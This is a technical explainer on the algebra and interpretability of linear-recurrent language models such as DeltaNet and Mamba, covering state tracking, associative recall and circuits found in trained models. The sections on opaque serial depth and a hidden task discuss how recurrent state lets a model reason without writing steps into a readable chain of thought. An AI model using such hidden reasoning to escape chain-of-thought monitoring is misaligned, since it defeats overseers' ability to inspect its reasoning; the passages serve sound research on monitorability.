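Multiplying this matrix by k gives k − βk(kᵀk) = (1 − β)k, because kᵀk is 1. Any vector perpendicular to k stays the same. So the eigenvalue along k is 1 − β, and all the others are 1. At β = 0 the matrix changes nothing, at β = 1 it erases the component along k, and at β = 2 it reverses that component, which makes it a reflection.

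With k = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and swaps the two coordinates:

| β | Matrix rows | Effect on (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (5, 7) |
| 1 | (½, ½), (½, ½) | (6, 6) |
| 2 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (7, 5) |

The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can average two coordinates but not swap them. Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range to between 0 and 2, which allows swaps. On permutations of five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range fully learned to track swaps, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range stayed accurate only slightly past the training length. Mamba did poorly with either range.

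A permutation of five objects can take up to four swaps, but DeltaNet performs only one reflection per token. When each token could be any permutation of the five objects, every model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30. When Grazzi and colleagues spread each permutation over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. Language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters also trained stably with the wider range, which improved DeltaNet's predictions on code and mathematics.

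*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a reflection to each Mamba-3 block and reports better tracking of five-object permutations. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that four layers of DeltaNet, or of the related model RWKV-7, can multiply together an arbitrarily long list of 3 × 3 matrices. In the paper's experiments, both models learned this task and kept most of their accuracy on lists up to three times longer than in training, while transformers and Mamba did much worse.

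### Bilinear state transitions

In the designs so far, the transition matrix can be any function of the token. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, make it a linear one and drop the added term b:

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁, with A(x)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Wᵢⱼₖxₖ.

The update is bilinear in the state and the token. W is a third-order tensor like that of a bilinear layer, except that it pairs the state with the token instead of pairing an input with itself. If each token's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, W is a stack of matrices, one per token, and an analyst can look up what any token does to the state. For parity, the matrix for 0 could be the identity and the matrix for 1 could be one that swaps the two states. The same construction covers every finite-state machine, which is any system with a finite number of states and a rule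 for how each input moves it from one state to the next.

The price is size. Ebrahimi and Memisevic used states and token vectors with 256 entries each, so a full W has 256³, or about 16.8 million, parameters for a single layer. Cheaper versions divide the state into blocks that don't interact. They trained all the models on sequences of 2 to 10 inputs and tested them on sequences of 500, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy:

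| Model | Addition modulo 10 | Random machine with 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Full bilinear | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bilinear, 2 × 2 blocks | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Bilinear, diagonal | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| LSTM (a nonlinear recurrent network) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mamba, two layers | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The 2 × 2 blocks can rotate, which is enough for addition, but the diagonal version can only flip signs, which is enough for parity. Mamba's partial success on the random machines probably comes from inputs that send several states to the same new state, because the earlier history matters less after such an input and Mamba is good at forgetting.

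Ebrahimi and Memisevic also found that a bilinear recurrence can learn parity from two examples. They gave a diagonal model random transitions, froze them, and trained only the final linear readout on one even and one odd string. This works because the random transitions can already track parity. In each coordinate, the factors for the tokens 0 and 1 have opposite signs with probability ½, and the coordinate's sign then records parity. At least one of H coordinates has this property with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴴ, which is practically certain for H = 256. The frozen model scored 1.00 on strings of length 400, while versions with an added input-dependent term scored at most 0.07.

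A test at length 400 can't show whether the coordinate's sign follows the number of 1s or the number of 0s. If the negative factor belongs to the token 0, the sign follows the number of 0s. In a string of even length, the number of 0s is odd exactly when the number of 1s is, so the sign still gives the right answer, but in a string of odd length it gives the opposite one. The experiment does show how close a random starting point is to computing parity once the transitions can be negative and nothing is added to the state.

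Rotations are also easy to inspect, because each token has one angle per plane. Ebrahimi and Memisevic plotted the angles that one model had learned for addition modulo 10 and compared the angle for the number 1 with multiples of 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn. Small errors in the angles add up over long sequences. For addition modulo 3, an error of 0.12 degrees per token grows to 60 degrees after 500 tokens, halfway to the next answer. This may be why a version built only from rotations learned addition modulo 3 perfectly on short sequences but scored 0.00 at length 500.

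### Exact only for a given text

In Mamba and similar models, A and b depend nonlinearly on the token, so the algebra is exact only once the text is fixed. This is the main limit on analyzing these models.

In a Mamba layer, a feature's effect on the transition depends on which other features are present. For a coordinate with a built-in decay rate of 1, the transition is 1/(1 + eᶻ), where z is a linear function of the layer's input. The transition is about 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12 for z = 0, 1 and 2. If two features of the token each add 1 to z, then starting from z = 0, the first lowers the transition by 0.23 and the second by a further 0.15, so neither has a fixed effect. In a bilinear transition, a feature adds the same matrix to A whatever other features are present.

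Computing the transition for every token in the vocabulary would not get around this, even in the first layer, because Mamba also mixes each token with the three before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens. In later layers, the input depends on the entire text so far. In the two-layer solution for three objects, for example, the second layer's direction of rotation depends on the first layer's state.

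An analyst can still run the model on a text, record every A and b, and calculate exactly how much each token contributed to the state. The result describes that text and may not hold for another, as with the matrices Golden obtained by freezing ordinary transformers. The eigenvalue theorems hold for all texts, but they concern what a type of model can compute rather than what a particular trained model does compute.

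### Opaque serial depth

A state that passes from token to token also matters for monitoring. Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can read this reasoning for signs of bad behavior. In a transformer, information can get from the last layers back to the first only through the tokens the model writes, so long step-by-step reasoning has to appear in the text. A recurrent layer can also pass information through its state, which nobody can read directly.

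In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much reasoning an architecture allows without interpretable intermediate steps. They treat a model's run as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points that people can interpret, usually the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between marked points. Since many circuits compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is at most polynomial in the number of model parameters. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model analyzed to 11,662 for the largest.

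For a model with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the bounds are, up to constant factors,

transformer: L(log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T) log D

With 48 layers, 4,096 dimensions, 131,072 tokens and base-2 logarithms, the figure is about 1,400 for the transformer and about 1.6 million for the recurrent network. By this measure, recurrence appears to allow far more hidden reasoning.

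Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't treat linear recurrences separately, however, and their definition implies a much smaller bound for them. Applying the update (A₁, b₁) and then (A₂, b₂) has the same effect as the single update (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂). A parallel scan uses this fact to merge neighboring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. In the parity example, the transitions −1, 1, −1, −1 merge into −1 and 1, and those merge into −1, which takes two rounds instead of four steps. For 131,072 tokens, the scan takes 17 rounds. With diagonal transitions, the depth of the example model then falls to about the transformer's 1,400. With full matrices, where each round includes a matrix multiplication, it is about 10,000.

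A nonlinear update generally has no such shortcut, because two of them in a row don't merge into one update of the same form. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues quantify the contrast for models of fixed size on texts of growing length n. A transformer needs a depth of about log n. Any linear recurrence needs at most that depth times a small factor, which is about three for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. Some nonlinear recurrences probably need a depth of about (log n)². At those lengths, log n is 16 to 20, so (log n)² is 256 to 400. With numbers of unlimited precision, they probably need far more. An experiment on following a path through a network of points showed the same split. All the models learned the task, but only the nonlinear recurrence stayed accurate on networks larger than those in training. The distinction is of practical interest because *M²RNN* (2026) brings nonlinear recurrence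 back to language modeling.

A lot can still happen in the state of a model with low depth. A DeltaNet layer with the wider range of β could keep track of swaps through a chain of thought of any length without writing any of them down, although its depth would be close to a transformer's. The measure also depends on a judgment about which points people can interpret. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives a more specific rule based on natural language, as part of a proposal that AI companies share such information about their architectures.

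### A hidden task

One researcher used a toy task to test whether Mamba can reason without writing down its intermediate steps. The model read words such as "two" and "double" and had to do two calculations at once, both modulo 5. The first was to add up the number of letters in the words, and the model could write down every intermediate result. The second was to carry out the operations that the words named, such as adding two for "two" and multiplying by two for "double", and give only the final result.

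The researcher expected a four-layer Mamba to outperform a four-layer transformer because of its recurrence, but it did worse. Each coordinate of Mamba's state is updated separately. If one coordinate stands for "the value is 2" and another for "the value is 4", the word "double" should turn off the first and turn on the second, but the second coordinate's update can't depend on the first. After the researcher changed the recurrence so that coordinates could mix, the model solved the task. Removing the nonlinearity after the mixing step slightly improved the results, so hidden serial reasoning of this kind doesn't require a nonlinear recurrence.

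This outcome follows from the theorems. Starting from 1, adding two and then doubling gives 6, which is 1 modulo 5, while doubling and then adding two gives 4. Because the order of operations matters, a single diagonal layer can't do the task. Two layers could in principle, but only with complex-valued transitions, and Mamba's transitions are positive real numbers.

The models were tiny, and the researcher noted that longer training would probably have improved them. The transformers also used their depth poorly, needing about three extra layers for each additional hidden step. The researcher was somewhat reassured that the modified Mamba was far too slow for practical use. DeltaNet makes this less reassuring, because its reflections also mix coordinates but run efficiently on current hardware.

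## Recall from context in linear-recurrent models

A model needs only the current position to follow a chess game, but in other text it may have to look up a detail from much earlier, such as a phone number. The standard test is associative recall, in which the model reads pairs of keys and values, then sees one of the keys again and has to output its value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the right answer is 3. According to Hazy Research's *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits* (2024), this ability accounts for more than 80% of the difference in language-modeling quality between transformers and gated convolutions, an earlier family of designs without softmax attention.

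### A matrix that stores pairs

Linear attention works like the recurrent form of bilinear attention, but with a single key and query per token. Each token adds the product of its value v and key k to a matrix S, and a query q reads the matrix:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, output = Sₜqₜ

If S holds a single key-value pair, the output is v(k·q), the value multiplied by the match between key and query. The output is exactly v when the query equals a key of length one, and zero when the query is perpendicular to the key. With many pairs, the output is the sum of the values, each weighted by the match between its key and the query. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this mechanism is equivalent, apart from normalization, to a design from the early 1990s in which one network continually rewrites the weights of another.

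Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value 2, and the second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5. Since the values are single numbers, the state S has one row. The first token writes (2, 0) and the second adds (3, 4), making the state (5, 4). Reading with the first key gives 5 instead of 2, and reading with the second gives 6.2 instead of 5. The two keys have a dot product of 0.6, so each reading also includes 0.6 times the other value.

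### Correcting before writing

The delta rule, which Schlag and colleagues brought to linear attention, reduces this interference. Before writing, the layer reads what the memory already returns for the new key, and then it writes only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With β = 1, the state after the first token is (2, 0), which returns 1.2 for the second key. The layer therefore writes 3.8 instead of 5, which adds (2.28, 3.04) to the state and gives (4.28, 3.04). The second key now returns 5, but the first returns 4.28 instead of 2, because the second write added 0.6 × 3.8 = 2.28 to it. When β is 1, the newest pair is always correct, but storing it changes the values returned for older keys that overlap with the new one.

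The delta rule is most useful when a key repeats. If a text first gives a key the value 2 and later changes it to 7, plain addition returns 9 and the delta rule returns 7. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out that the delta rule also leaves the memory unchanged when the same key-value pair repeats, whereas plain addition would double the value returned.

The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on the squared error ½|Sk − v|². *FG²-GDN* notes that plain addition is also a gradient step, but on −(Sk)·v. This expression has no minimum, so the stored numbers can grow without limit.

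One step per pair is often not enough for exact recall. The state (2, 4.75) would return both values in the example exactly, and the delta rule would approach it if the model read the two pairs repeatedly. A second pass reduces the error for the first key from 2.28 to 0.82, but a text usually contains each pair only once.

### Why a fixed size limits recall

With more pairs, an exact state may not exist. For example, a third pair with the key (0, 1) and the value 1 would require the second entry of the state to be 1, but the first two pairs require it to be 4.75.

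At most d keys with d entries can be perpendicular to one another, so Schlag and colleagues conclude that a linear attention layer makes retrieval errors once it has stored more than d key-value pairs. Longer keys, as in bilinear attention, raise this limit but don't remove it. The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* extends the point to any model with a fixed-size memory. Such a memory has a finite number of states, so some sufficiently long texts must leave it in the same state, and the model can't then give them different answers.

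Softmax attention avoids this by storing every key and value separately, in a memory that grows with the text. It can also distinguish overlapping keys. If a softmax head multiplies the scores in the two-key example by 10, it returns 2.05 for the first key and 4.95 for the second.

### Four updates in one notation

Newer designs add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. In the formulas below, S is the state before the token and keys have length one.

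| Design | New state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | αS + vkᵀ |
| DeltaNet | S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ |

Multiplying out the delta rule gives the DeltaNet formula. Its transition matrix, which here acts on each row of S, can swap coordinates when β is allowed to go up to 2.

The decay gate α shrinks everything in the memory by the same factor. The write strength β controls how far the new value replaces the old one. The new reading for the current key is 1 − β times the old reading, after any decay, plus β times the new value. The write also changes readings for keys that overlap with the current one, but not for perpendicular keys. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combines the two mechanisms because DeltaNet can replace one pair but can't quickly clear the memory when the subject changes, while Mamba-2 can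 forget one pair only by fading all of them.

The two-key example shows both effects, with α = ½ and β = 1 at the second token:

| Design | State | First key (correct: 2) | Second key (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (5, 4) | 5 | 6.2 |
| Mamba-2 | (4, 4) | 4 | 5.6 |
| DeltaNet | (4.28, 3.04) | 4.28 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | (3.64, 3.52) | 3.64 | 5 |

Decay happens to bring the first reading closer to 2. In the Mamba-2 row, the reading of 4 is the sum of 1 from the decayed first pair and 3 from the second pair.

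DeltaNet's readings can also be split into contributions from each token. The second token changes the first token's entry from (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96), which is perpendicular to the second key and so adds nothing to the reading at that key. The first reading, 4.28, is the sum of 1.28 from the first token and 3 from the second.

Different sets of key-value pairs can produce the same state. For example, storing 5 under (1, 0) and 4 under (0, 1) also gives (5, 4). Identifying the stored pairs therefore still requires a record of the run. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) observes that Mamba and Mamba-2 don't represent key-value pairs explicitly and proposes a state-space model with a separate memory whose stored pairs can be inspected directly.

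### Testing the gates

Yang and colleagues compared three of these designs at 1.3 billion parameters by hiding one item in a long text and asking for it at the end. These are the scores, in percent, for texts of about 4,000 tokens:

| Design | Pass-key in repetitive filler | Number in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0 | 18.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4 | 56.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4 | 92.2 |

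The results fit the formulas. Repetitive filler adds little new content to the memory, so DeltaNet keeps the pass-key, while Mamba-2's decay gradually erases it. Ordinary prose keeps adding new key-value pairs, which DeltaNet cannot clear quickly.

Whole architectures usually differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one gate. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Its model has separate erase and write gates, each with its own value for every coordinate. A control model has the same gates, state size and number of parameters, but uses plain addition in place of the delta rule's correction. The control predicted ordinary text almost as well, but scored 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 points lower on three retrieval tests. The correction therefore helps recall in a way that the gates alone do not. Letting the erase gate go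 up to 2, which helps DeltaNet with state tracking, made no consistent difference.

The evidence on decay is less clear. In *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) used sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol can have several meanings and the model must tell from context which one applies. DeltaNet got 50% right and Gated DeltaNet 87%, falling to 41% and 76% with random noise between the symbols. Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute DeltaNet's low scores to its inability to forget quickly, but the gated model's state was also twice as large.

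They also found that it matters how a model coordinates forgetting with writing. In Mamba and Mamba-2, a single quantity controls both, so a token that writes strongly also erases strongly. (The formula for Mamba-2 above leaves this out.) GLA, a form of linear attention that controls the two separately, scored 50% when the gaps contained symbols that broke the grammar's rules, compared with 64% for Mamba-2.

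By contrast, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Attention Architectures* that plain DeltaNet predicted text slightly better than Gated DeltaNet in all four matched comparisons at 350 million parameters. They trained each model only once. Their measure covers all predictions, including the many that don't depend on clearing a cluttered memory, so the two results may not conflict.

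Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each key coordinate its own decay rate, did better than both in the same comparisons. In *FG²-GDN*'s tests of hybrid models, Kimi Delta Attention scored 31.4% on a retrieval task with many competing keys, compared with 10.6% for Gated DeltaNet. But it did worse than Gated DeltaNet at following chains of variable assignments, and the two had almost the same average over 13 tasks.

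### Which architectures learn associative recall

The formulas describe what a layer can store, but a trained model may use its memory differently. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) examines how trained models solve recall tasks.

They trained small two-layer models of seven kinds on texts with 32 key-value pairs followed by one query. The keys and values came from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, and the pairings were random, so a model could not memorize them. At the largest width, 256, the models gave the correct answer these average probabilities:

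| Architecture | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100% |
| Based | 98.5% |
| Mamba | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% |
| Hyena | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% |
| H3 | 1.0% |

The Based model alternates layers of short convolutions with layers of linear attention. A short convolution replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and the few before it, using fixed weights. The bottom three models are earlier designs built mainly from convolutions.

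### Restoring a corrupted key

A linear attention layer computes k and v from the same position, but in "C 3" the key C and the value 3 are separate tokens. Before the recurrence can store 3 under C, information about both tokens must reach one position. In a transformer, the first attention layer does this by copying the key to the value's position, where an induction head in the second layer attends to it.

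To test whether the other architectures do the same, Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key in the text with a different one, which made the models fail. They then took the vector at one position from a run on the original text and inserted it into the run on the corrupted text, between the first and second layers. If the model then gave the right answer, that position must have carried the missing information.

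Recovery at the value means the first layer had already attached the key to the value, as in induction. Recovery at the query means the first layer had already retrieved the answer. Recovery at the key would mean the second layer performed the entire recall.

| Architecture | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
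| Based | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Attention and Based use induction across two layers to recall information from context, while Mamba and DeltaNet perform recall entirely in the first layer. Tests of one-layer models confirmed this. Mamba reached 96% accuracy, slightly more than with two layers, and attention failed.

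### Mamba's short convolutions

These results don't show how a single Mamba layer pairs keys with values. The pairing could happen in the layer's state-space part, a linear recurrence, which is the more obvious candidate. It could also happen in the short convolution before the recurrence, which combines each token with the previous three.

Arora and colleagues trained versions of Mamba with narrower convolutions. The model learned the recall task when the convolution covered at least two tokens, but failed to learn it when the convolution covered only one or was removed. Based also failed without its short convolution. Hyena has a short convolution too and still did badly, so a short convolution is necessary in Mamba and Based but not enough in every design.

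They then repeated the restoration experiment inside Mamba's layers, on the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the position of the next key. In "C 3 F", for example, the vector at F then also carries information about C and 3. In the tenth model, the second layer's convolution moved information about the key to the position of the value.

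Mamba therefore does use a form of induction, but the convolution forms the pairs and the state-space part only retrieves the result later. Based divides the work in the same way, but its convolution and linear attention are in separate layers, so the first experiment could already detect the intermediate step. Arora and colleagues did not look inside DeltaNet's layers in this way, so where it forms its pairs is unknown.

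### Recall from a tree

Related words in ordinary language are often not adjacent. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the model has to connect "chicken" with "John" although other words could come between them. To test this, they designed a second task, associative treecall. An artificial grammar generates each text as a tree in which some symbols are the parents of others, and the query is about one parent-child pair. Because the distance between parent and child varies, a rule such as "take the next token" doesn't work.

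Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at every width, and most of the architectures used the same mechanism as before. However, a model can partly guess the answers because some query-answer pairs are more common than others. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible pairs out of training, the widest attention model was 96% accurate on familiar pairs and 68% accurate on new ones.

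The convolution was not essential here. Mamba without it still reached 93.4% at the largest width, compared with 92.2% for Based. Restoring the vector at the value now recovered most of the performance, which means Mamba had learned induction across two layers, as attention does. With no convolution, only the recurrence could move information between tokens, so the first layer's state-space part must have done the pairing.

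### Tractable algebra in the wrong place

The computation an analyst wants to explain may happen outside the component whose algebra is easiest to follow. Someone who studied only the recurrence in Mamba could calculate exactly what each position contributed to an answer. They could trace the 3 in the example to the position of F, but they couldn't explain why it came from there, because the reason lies outside the recurrence.

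The convolution is linear, with four fixed weights per coordinate. But Mamba applies a nonlinear function after it, so an analyst can't multiply the convolution's weights into those of the recurrence. Gated DeltaNet-2 also passes its queries, keys and values through short convolutions and the same kind of nonlinear function, so an analysis of its delta rule alone could miss the same step.

The formulas also could not have shown where the pairing happens. In models with the same recurrence, the convolution did the pairing on one task, and the recurrence did it on the other once the convolution was removed. Arora and colleagues found this by intervening on trained models, the kind of experimental work that analyzing the weights was supposed to reduce. Their models were small and trained only on artificial data, so a large Mamba trained on ordinary text may divide the work differently.

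## Circuits found in trained Mamba language models

Researchers have also studied Mamba models trained on ordinary text, with up to seven billion parameters. For any text, the linear recurrence shows exactly how the state carries information from one position to another. But most findings come from methods developed for transformers, such as disabling a component and measuring what the model can no longer do.

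### Mamba's hidden attention

A Mamba layer splits its input into hundreds or thousands of channels, each with one number per token and a small state of its own. For one coordinate of that state, the recurrence is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ, with output yₜ = cₜhₜ.

Here x is the channel's input, and the layer computes a, b and c from the current token's vector. If the state starts at zero, the third output is

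y₃ = c₃a₃a₂b₁x₁ + c₃a₃b₂x₂ + c₃b₃x₃.

The factor that multiplies each input works like an attention weight, as Ali, Zimerman and Wolf point out in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2025). They collect these factors in a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input.

Suppose the second token has a = 0.5 and the third has a = 0.8, while the three tokens have b = 1, 2 and 1 and c = 1, 1 and 2. The matrix is then:

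| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2 |

For the inputs 5, 1 and 3, the third output is 0.8 × 5 + 3.2 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 13.2. The recurrence gives the states 5, 4.5 and 6.6, and multiplying the last state by 2 also gives 13.2.

Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. They also depend on the tokens in between, which the weights in bilinear attention do not. If the second token had a = 0.1, the first token's weight in the third output would fall from 0.8 to 0.16.

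There are also far too many of these matrices to inspect individually. Ali and colleagues cite a small vision model with 384 channels per layer, compared with three heads in a similar transformer. They therefore average the matrices over channels to get one map per layer. On a question-answering benchmark, relevance maps built from the matrices identified important tokens about as well as established methods do for transformers of similar size.

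### Convolution, gate and normalization

The hidden attention matrix covers only the recurrence. Before the recurrence, a Mamba layer applies a short convolution and then the SiLU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies the result by a gate computed from the current token, and Mamba-2 also normalizes the result. Because of the convolution, a matrix column labeled with one token describes a mixture of that token and the few before it.

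*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds the missing steps by treating the convolution as a separate filter that mixes neighboring tokens, and by writing the gate, the SiLU and the normalization as diagonal matrices that depend on the data. For example, the SiLU multiplies its input z by a number s(z) between 0 and 1. For a given text, s(z) is fixed, so the step is linear. The result describes only that text, as with the matrices that Golden obtained from transformers.

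In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trace each output back to the original tokens. They split the convolution into one term per token, follow each term through the recurrence, and multiply it by the gate's value on that text. They treat Mamba-2's normalization as a fixed scaling.

The SiLU makes it hard to separate the tokens' contributions, because applying it to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each term and adding the results. If two tokens each contribute 1, the SiLU of their total is 1.76, but the SiLUs of the separate contributions add up to 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso still apply it to each contribution separately, because this had the smallest error of the approximations they tried. In a 48-layer Mamba-2, the average error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third.

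They also removed this SiLU from the model and trained it further. The decomposition error fell to zero, and the model scored 83.3 on a measure of translation quality, compared with 83.6 for a model that kept the SiLU and had the same extra training. The SiLU had prevented an exact decomposition but, at least in this model, contributed very little. The gate and the recurrence's coefficients still depend on the text, so the exact decomposition has to be recomputed for each text.

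Including the convolution and gate makes the maps considerably more accurate. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens, a task in which the source of each output token is known. For Mamba-2, LATIM's maps had an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for hidden attention alone. On German-to-English translation, they compared each method's best layer with human-marked word alignments. LATIM's error rate was 0.44 to 0.52, depending on the model, and hidden attention's was about 0.85. This test assumes that the model links words as a human translator would, which may not be true.

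### Channels that remember the beginning

The linear recurrence also lets researchers calculate how long each channel retains information. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of statements such as "Mike likes Todd" and then asked the models to complete one statement from the list. The models recalled the first and last statements best.

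To find out how the model retains the first statement, Airlangga and colleagues multiplied each channel's transitions over the whole text, which gives the fraction of the earliest content that remains at the end. They selected the channels in which more than 70% of the state's coordinates kept at least 70% of that content. Keeping that much over 100 tokens requires transitions that average about 0.996. In Falcon Mamba 7B, these channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

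They then set the selected channels' transitions to zero at the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of the first statement dropped sharply, while doing the same to as many random channels had little effect. The method also worked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, although the largest drop there required lowering both thresholds to 50%.

This is the clearest example of a finding that depends on the recurrence being linear. Softmax attention has no transitions to multiply, and in a nonlinear recurrence the effect of a transition depends on the state. Still, the calculation required running the model on a text, and it measures how much of its content a channel keeps without identifying that content. The intervention was needed to show that the model uses these channels.

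Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, made a similar selection without using any text. A Mamba transition is a learned decay factor raised to the power Δ, a step size that the layer computes from the current token. Endy and colleagues ignored Δ and ranked the channels by the learned factor alone. They then blocked some channels from carrying information about the subject of a sentence to its last token. Blocking the slowest-decaying third harmed factual recall about as much as blocking every channel, while blocking the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect.

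Experiment confirmed this prediction from the weights. The prediction is not surprising, because the information has to last for several tokens and a channel whose state decays quickly is unlikely to preserve it.

### Following a fact through the layers

The main experiment by Endy and colleagues adapts attention knockout, a transformer method that sets the attention weights between two positions to zero and measures the effect on the answer. In Mamba, they set the corresponding entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero, in nine consecutive layers at a time. They used 672 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in the study already completed correctly.

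Blocking information from the subject (e.g. "Beats Music") to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon Mamba and GPT-2. GPT-2 depended on the relation (e.g. "is owned by") in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models needed it mainly in the later ones. GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the text, but the Mamba models did not.

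The researchers used the algebra to choose where to intervene, but their findings came from the intervention itself, and one result suggests caution. In Mamba-1, preventing the last token from contributing to its own output in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this, and they acknowledge that a knockout puts the model in an unnatural condition, so some of the effects may come from the disruption rather than from the loss of particular information.

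The knockout also leaves in place the convolution, which can copy information about the subject to the next position before the recurrence starts. Zeroing the subject's own columns doesn't block that copy.

Other transformer methods needed less adaptation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that ROME, a technique developed to edit single facts in GPT models, also works on Mamba in a range of layers. It worked best on a layer's output matrix, which is outside the recurrence.

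### A circuit for finding the right name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, partly worked out how a 48-layer, 370-million-parameter Mamba completes sentences that call for one particular name. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the text ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The answer is Lucas, the only person named once. The model gets about 96% of such sentences right.

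They first looked for the layers that matter by replacing a layer's input at one position with the input from a similar sentence containing a different name, then checking whether the answer changed. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

Next they used the same kind of replacement to stop every layer from moving relevant information between tokens, then restored the layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they had to restore. Layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them, so layer 0 seems to mostly process each token separately.

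Inside layer 39, the convolution moves each name forward by one position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso established this by replacing the convolution's inputs one at a time and finding that, at the position just after a name, the input that mattered came from the previous token. Arora and colleagues found a similar shift in small models trained on associative recall. After this shift, the recurrence carries the names to the last token, the only position where the layer's output matters for the task.

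Because the recurrence adds to its state linearly, the researchers suspected that the layer also represents names linearly. For each name, they averaged the vectors that enter the recurrence. They subtracted one name's average from the vector in a sentence and added another name's average. The model's answer changed to the intended name more than 95% of the time.

The averages for the first three names in a sentence were interchangeable with each other, but much less so with those for the fourth and fifth names, which repeat earlier ones. Some layer before 39 must mark the repeated names, because layer 39's convolution can't reach back far enough to detect them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know how the earlier layers do this, how the later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer, or why the names move forward by one position.

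The linear recurrence motivated the name-swapping experiment, but researchers can replace and average activations in any architecture. The experiment changed the input to the recurrence, so it shows how that input, rather than the state, represents names.

### Steering a bottleneck

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve models as well as explain them. Mohan and colleagues split the weights of a 130-million-parameter Mamba into sparsely used components and computed statistics for each layer. Layer 20 had unusually high entropy, a measure of how evenly a layer's activity is spread over its components. They interpreted this as a bottleneck and traced much of it to the constant term that helps set Δ.

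They then looked for parts of the layer's activity that vary strongly with Δ and selected 668 of 768. Whenever the model ran, they multiplied 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2. The method improved scores by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, with settings tuned once per model.

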